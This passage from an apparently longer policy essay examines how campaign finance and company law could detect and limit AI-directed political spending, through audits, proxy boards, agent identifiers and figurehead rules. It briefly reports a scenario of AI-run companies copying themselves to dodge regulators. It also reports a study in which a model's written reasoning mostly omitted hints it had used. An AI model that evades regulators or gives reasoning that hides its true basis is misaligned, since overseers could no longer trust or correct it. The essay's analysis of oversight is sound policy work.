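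Other states oppose the Act itself. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that in June more than two dozen Republican attorneys general urged the Supreme Court to hear a constitutional challenge to the Act, which the Eleventh Circuit had upheld. The government has asked the justices not to take the case because the new rule may have left nothing to decide, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*. Since the exemption is only a regulation, a later administration could withdraw it, but would then have to collect the deleted reports again.

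H.R. 2816, a House bill sponsored by the Missouri Democrat Wesley Bell, would make it a crime to create or use a company with the intent to hide a foreign national's political contribution. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. The bill is in the Judiciary Committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Foreign contributions and straw donations are already illegal, so the bill would mainly let prosecutors charge people for creating or using the company as well as for the contribution.

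It would cover an owner in case 4 who formed the AIC to disguise a donation, but not one whose AI agent gave money unprompted, because nobody meant to hide anything. It also wouldn't help anyone find either owner.

### Why AI direction is harder to prove than nationality

Somebody outside the company usually has a record of its owner's nationality, such as the government that issued the owner's passport or another that may have stamped it. An owner can hide these records for years, but once an investigator has them, the owner's nationality is hard to dispute.

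No office keeps a record of who makes a company's decisions. That depends on how people and software behave from one decision to the next, and it can change when a diligent director replaces a lazy one. The usual proof that a human decided something is a signature, but people can sign documents without reviewing them. During the foreclosure crisis that followed the 2008 crash, a GMAC Mortgage employee named Jeffrey Stephan testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute throughout the working day. In many of them he swore that he knew the facts of the case, though he had not checked them. This came out because the homeowners' lawyers questioned him under oath.

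Company law has ways to identify who directs a company beyond the people who sign for it. In Britain, a *shadow director* is a person on whose "directions or instructions" the real directors are "accustomed to act". The Court of Appeal has held that advice can count as directions or instructions, and that the directors need not have given up their own discretion. Australia's definition of a company "officer" also covers people who take part in its decisions without holding the title, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. Both definitions apply only to persons, but a legislature could write a similar one for software. It would have to deal with the British exception for professional advisers, since boards would describe their AI systems as advisers.

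A Dutch case came closer to the problem. Uber had deactivated drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. European data protection law gives people rights against purely automated decisions, so the outcome depended on whether the human review was real. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had. A court can evidently decide such a question, at least when the company has to produce the evidence.

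### Investigating the board in case 2

Suppose the corporation in case 2 makes furniture. Over two years its AI system has proposed 24 political payments, and its five directors have approved all of them. They may have read each memo and agreed with it, or they may have waved the whole batch through before lunch. An investigator with access to the company's records could look at:

- **Review times.** If each memo is 12 pages long, the 24 memos come to 288 pages, or nearly ten hours of reading at two minutes a page. A director who had the files open for 25 minutes in total did not read them. ProPublica used this kind of evidence in 2023, when it reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected with the help of a computer system. Cigna disputed the account.
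- **The AI system's instructions.** If the directors told it to look for candidates who favour cheaper timber imports, and revised that wording after an argument, they made the most important choice themselves. If it was running on the vendor's default settings, they probably didn't.
- **The rate of overruling**, including anything short of rejection. Directors who never voted no but halved three payments and sent back 40 questions have a very different record from directors who did nothing.
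- **The order of events.** A vote was a formality if the software had already booked the advertising space.
- **Gaps in service.** If the system was offline for two months before an election and the company's political spending stopped, the directors were probably not the ones driving it.
- **The directors' own accounts.** An investigator could question them separately about why the company supported a particular congressman.

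An auditor could also plant a bad recommendation, such as backing a candidate who wants to double the tariff on timber, and see whether anybody objects. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays. One test could reveal more than years of approvals, but the auditor would have to stop it before any money moved.

Some of this evidence is easy to fake. A director can leave a file open during lunch, and a chatbot can write the 40 questions. The records may also be missing. An AIC must document its manager's actions, but the furniture maker has no such duty and may have deleted its logs.

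### Requiring human control

When logs are missing, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the law restricts "AI-directed entities", the government has to prove that software directs the furniture maker, and without logs it will probably lose. If the law instead requires a human to decide, and requires the company to show that one did, the company will probably lose. The second version also avoids the need to define an AI system, because it would apply in the same way whether the company used a chatbot, a spreadsheet formula or a coin toss.

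The Constitution limits how far this can go. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that gave a tax exemption only to people who showed that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. It reasoned that people who have to prove their speech is lawful will say less. A rule that required a company to record who decided on its political spending, and penalised it for having no record, would therefore be less likely to be struck down than one that presumed the spending to be illegal. The government can require more of a company that wants something from it, such as a licence or a contract, and two branches of foreign-ownership law show what it can require.

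#### The airline test

American citizens must hold at least 75% of the votes in a US airline. The president and two-thirds of the directors and other managing officers must also be citizens. Even then, the airline must be under citizens' "actual control", which the Department of Transportation judges case by case. It looks for anything that gives a foreigner a substantial ability to influence the airline, including vetoes, loans, buyout rights, important contracts and personal ties.

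Virgin America applied for permission to fly in December 2005. Richard Branson's British company, the Virgin Group, would have a quarter of the votes and American investment funds the rest. The chief executive, Fred Reid, was an American who had been president of Delta. A year later the US Department of Transportation tentatively refused, because the Virgin Group had planned the business, chosen Reid, and licensed its brand to the airline on terms that restricted what the airline could do.

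The airline offered to put the Virgin Group's voting shares in a trust, reduce the group's vetoes, loosen the brand licence and replace Reid. The department gave final approval in May 2007, and one of its conditions was that Reid leave.

Reid's removal is the useful precedent for AI. He met the citizenship requirement, but he owed his job to the party that the law meant to keep from controlling the airline. A manager whom an AI agent hires and can fire is in the same position. In case 2, an investigator following this approach would ask who nominated the directors, and whether they could cancel the contract for the AI system without ruining the business. That contract might restrict them as much as the brand licence restricted the airline.

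The test works because few companies have to take it. Virgin America's application took 17 months, and the department had to review Virgin America's ownership again in 2009 after Alaska Airlines, a competitor, complained. It confirmed Virgin America's status in January 2010. Nobody could examine millions of companies this closely. "Substantial ability to influence" is also too broad a standard for AI, for the same reason the FCC declined to treat all foreign influence as control.

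#### Proxy boards at defence contractors

The Department of Defense allows foreigners to own companies that do secret work, but it puts a barrier between the owner and the secrets. A company that wants a security clearance has to declare its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and contracts. The remedy then depends on how much power the foreigner has:

1. If the foreign investor has a minority stake and no right to a board seat, the board may only need to pass a resolution that excludes the investor from classified work.
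2. An investor with a board seat but no control needs a *security control agreement*, which adds at least one independent director.
3. An owner that does control the company can keep some directors under a *special security agreement*, but independent American directors, whom the government approves, must outnumber them. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British weapons maker, works this way.
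4. Under a *proxy agreement*, the owner hands its votes to at least three American citizens who have security clearances and no previous ties to the company or the owner. They run the business and need the owner's consent only for a few major steps, such as selling it, merging it or closing it down. The owner still collects the profits.

The last two also require a board security committee, controls on visits and electronic messages between the company and its owner, and a yearly report to the government.

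A legislature could adapt the proxy agreement for AI by letting the software go on running the business while three people with no other connection to the company controlled its political money. They would set the budget and choose the recipients, and the software could not dismiss them or cut their pay. The agreement's controls on messages are the part most worth copying. If the furniture maker in case 2 had to keep everything its AI system sent to the directors about politics, an investigator could see which options the directors never received.

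Three proxies at $50,000 each would cost the company $150,000 a year. That is 3% of election spending for a company that spends $5 million, but it would be absurd for a bakery that gives $5,000, so the duty would need a high threshold. In case 3, the citizen could make the choices personally without paying anyone. The arrangement would also work mechanically in case 5, although it is hard to say whose political views three strangers would be expressing with an ownerless company's money.

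### Hoel and Aguirre's proposals

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue for human control over AI systems generally. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Much of their working paper is about whether AI is conscious in a way that would justify personhood, and they conclude that today's systems are not. They also fear that AI will acquire rights by a shorter route, through companies it runs. In a summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) applies this concern to elections, arguing that because companies can give money to super PACs, an AI that runs a company could too.

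They call such companies machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their main scenario. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group goes to court and moves any assets the regulator could reach to existing or new sister companies. The people running a competing company would risk prison as well as fines if they broke the same law.

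This scenario is less of a threat to American elections than to consumers or creditors. A company with a Marshall Islands charter is a foreign national under the ban on campaign money, so it may not spend on candidates at all. The group would have to form the companies that donate in Delaware or another state, which costs little but puts those companies within reach of American courts.

Hoel and Aguirre make three main proposals about control. Every company chartered or operating in a jurisdiction should have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. A national registry should give each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, that ties it to a human supervisor. Developers should not be allowed to build AI that reasons in a form people cannot read, because a court may need to know why a company acted.

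The first proposal would outlaw the company in case 5. Its effect on case 3 depends on what "real control" means, since the citizen could dissolve the AIC at any time but has never taken part in its decisions. The proposal would also cover a vending-machine business that spends nothing on politics. That breadth might make it easier to defend in court, as it might for any general law on company control.

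The demand for readable reasoning addresses a problem, because prosecutors of a company usually have to show what its employees intended. According to Markovic, an M-corp's intentions would be spread over reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. At one minute each, a million documents would take one full-time investigator about eight years, so the investigator would need AI to read them.

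Readable logs may also be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model hints to the answers on test questions, and found that when the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. That model is old now, but a log still may not contain the true reason for a donation. Records of what the software did, such as which candidates it left out and when it booked the advertisements, are harder to dispute.

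*Should AIs be people too*, from the Future of Life Institute, compares an AI with legal personhood to a foreign subsidiary. A firm could have the AI entity take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, then let the entity fail when something goes wrong. A political consultancy could do this with an AIC that makes one illegal donation and then folds. California has closed part of this gap for ordinary lawsuits. Under AB 316, in effect since January 2026, people sued for harm involving an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defense that the AI acted on its own. Congress could add a similar rule to campaign finance law.

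### Identifiers for AI agents

Several groups are working on something like the licence plate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes one in detail, as part of the proposal for A-corps, which are AI-run companies with human owners. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which means tying each action by an AI to a human, from "thick" identity, which means telling the AI agents themselves apart. The second is hard when agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and nothing done without it would legally count as the company's act. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs.

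Campaign treasurers can ask a doubtful donor for a passport but have no equivalent check for software. If the law required a certificate with every donation from an AI-run company, a treasurer could verify it in seconds and see which human owned the donor. If the certificate also named the underlying model, a regulator could work out how much of a super PAC's money came from companies that run on one developer's system.

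Engineers have designed parts of such a system. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry that links each AI agent to an accountable owner and keeps one record in a central database and another on a blockchain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) argues for cryptographic identifiers that are unique without a central provider. Such identifiers are convenient for commerce but risky for elections, because an operator who can generate one can generate 10,000. A donor register would need someone to check the human behind each identifier.

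None of this is compulsory yet. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that the United States had no federal law on AI identity, and that no technical standard covered the whole chain of delegation, in which one AI agent hands a task to another, which may hand it on again. A donation could easily pass through such a chain.

An identifier has the same limitation as a real licence plate, which leads the police to a car's owner but doesn't prove who was driving. In case 2, a certificate would confirm that the furniture maker sent the money, which its bank already knows, but wouldn't show whether the directors had read the memos. In case 6, where an AI agent spreads messages with no company behind it, social networks could refuse agents without an identifier. That would stop agents that are openly AI, but somebody who runs a freely available model at home could leave out the identifier and have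 the software pose as a human.

### The risk of a figurehead

Any rule that requires a responsible human creates a market for people willing to fill that role in name only. This has happened with company directors. In 1998 a British government review found that the 575 or so residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships. Three of them held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre concede they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

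Even a sincere human may provide little oversight. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They defer to the software's mistakes and sometimes override its correct decisions. The directors in case 2 could be honest and still approve everything.

How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the government mainly wants somebody to question and fine, a figurehead with a known address is a great improvement on case 5. But a figurehead defeats the rule if the purpose is to have a human choose which candidates get the money.

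The usual reply is to make a human personally liable. Under Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations", which President Javier Milei's government has sent to Congress, the most autonomous kind of company needs a human representative to sign whatever legally requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). The representative could easily be a figurehead. The promoter has much more reason to be careful, but mainly about how the company starts, and most political donations would come later.

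A fine alone mostly determines how much someone will charge to act as a figurehead. Someone who faces a $50,000 penalty and a 2% chance of getting caught has an expected loss of $1,000, which a company with a large political budget can easily cover. A person with no savings has even less to lose. Prison is harder to compensate for, but a figurehead can deliberately avoid learning what prosecutors would normally have to prove they knew.

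American law can sometimes hold people responsible for a violation without proof that they knew about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. He had left the cleaning to subordinates, but his position gave him the authority to prevent the problem. Courts would be warier of such a rule for political speech. In 1959 the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for an obscene book whose contents he might not have known, because booksellers would then stock only what they had inspected. A civil penalty for failing to take reasonable care would be easier to defend and would still apply to people who sign without reading.

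Requiring the responsible human to have the competence and time for the job would target figureheads more directly. The European Union's AI Act provides for people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee high-risk systems. For political spending, the law could require the responsible human to be an owner or a senior manager, which would exclude most people who rent out their names. It could also limit how many companies one person may answer for. India bars anyone from being a director of more than 20 companies at once. Under the same limit, an operator who wanted 10,000 AI-directed donors would have to recruit at least 500 people and keep them all quiet.

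A regulator would do better to interview people than to set minimum reading times, which would be easy to fake. It could pick 2% of payments at random and ask whoever approved each one to explain it, in person and without notes. A company that made 20 payments a year would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one interview. The questions could be simple, such as what the candidate had promised and which alternatives the company had turned down. A figurehead could prepare with the software's help and might do well, but would have to prepare for every payment or hope not to be picked.
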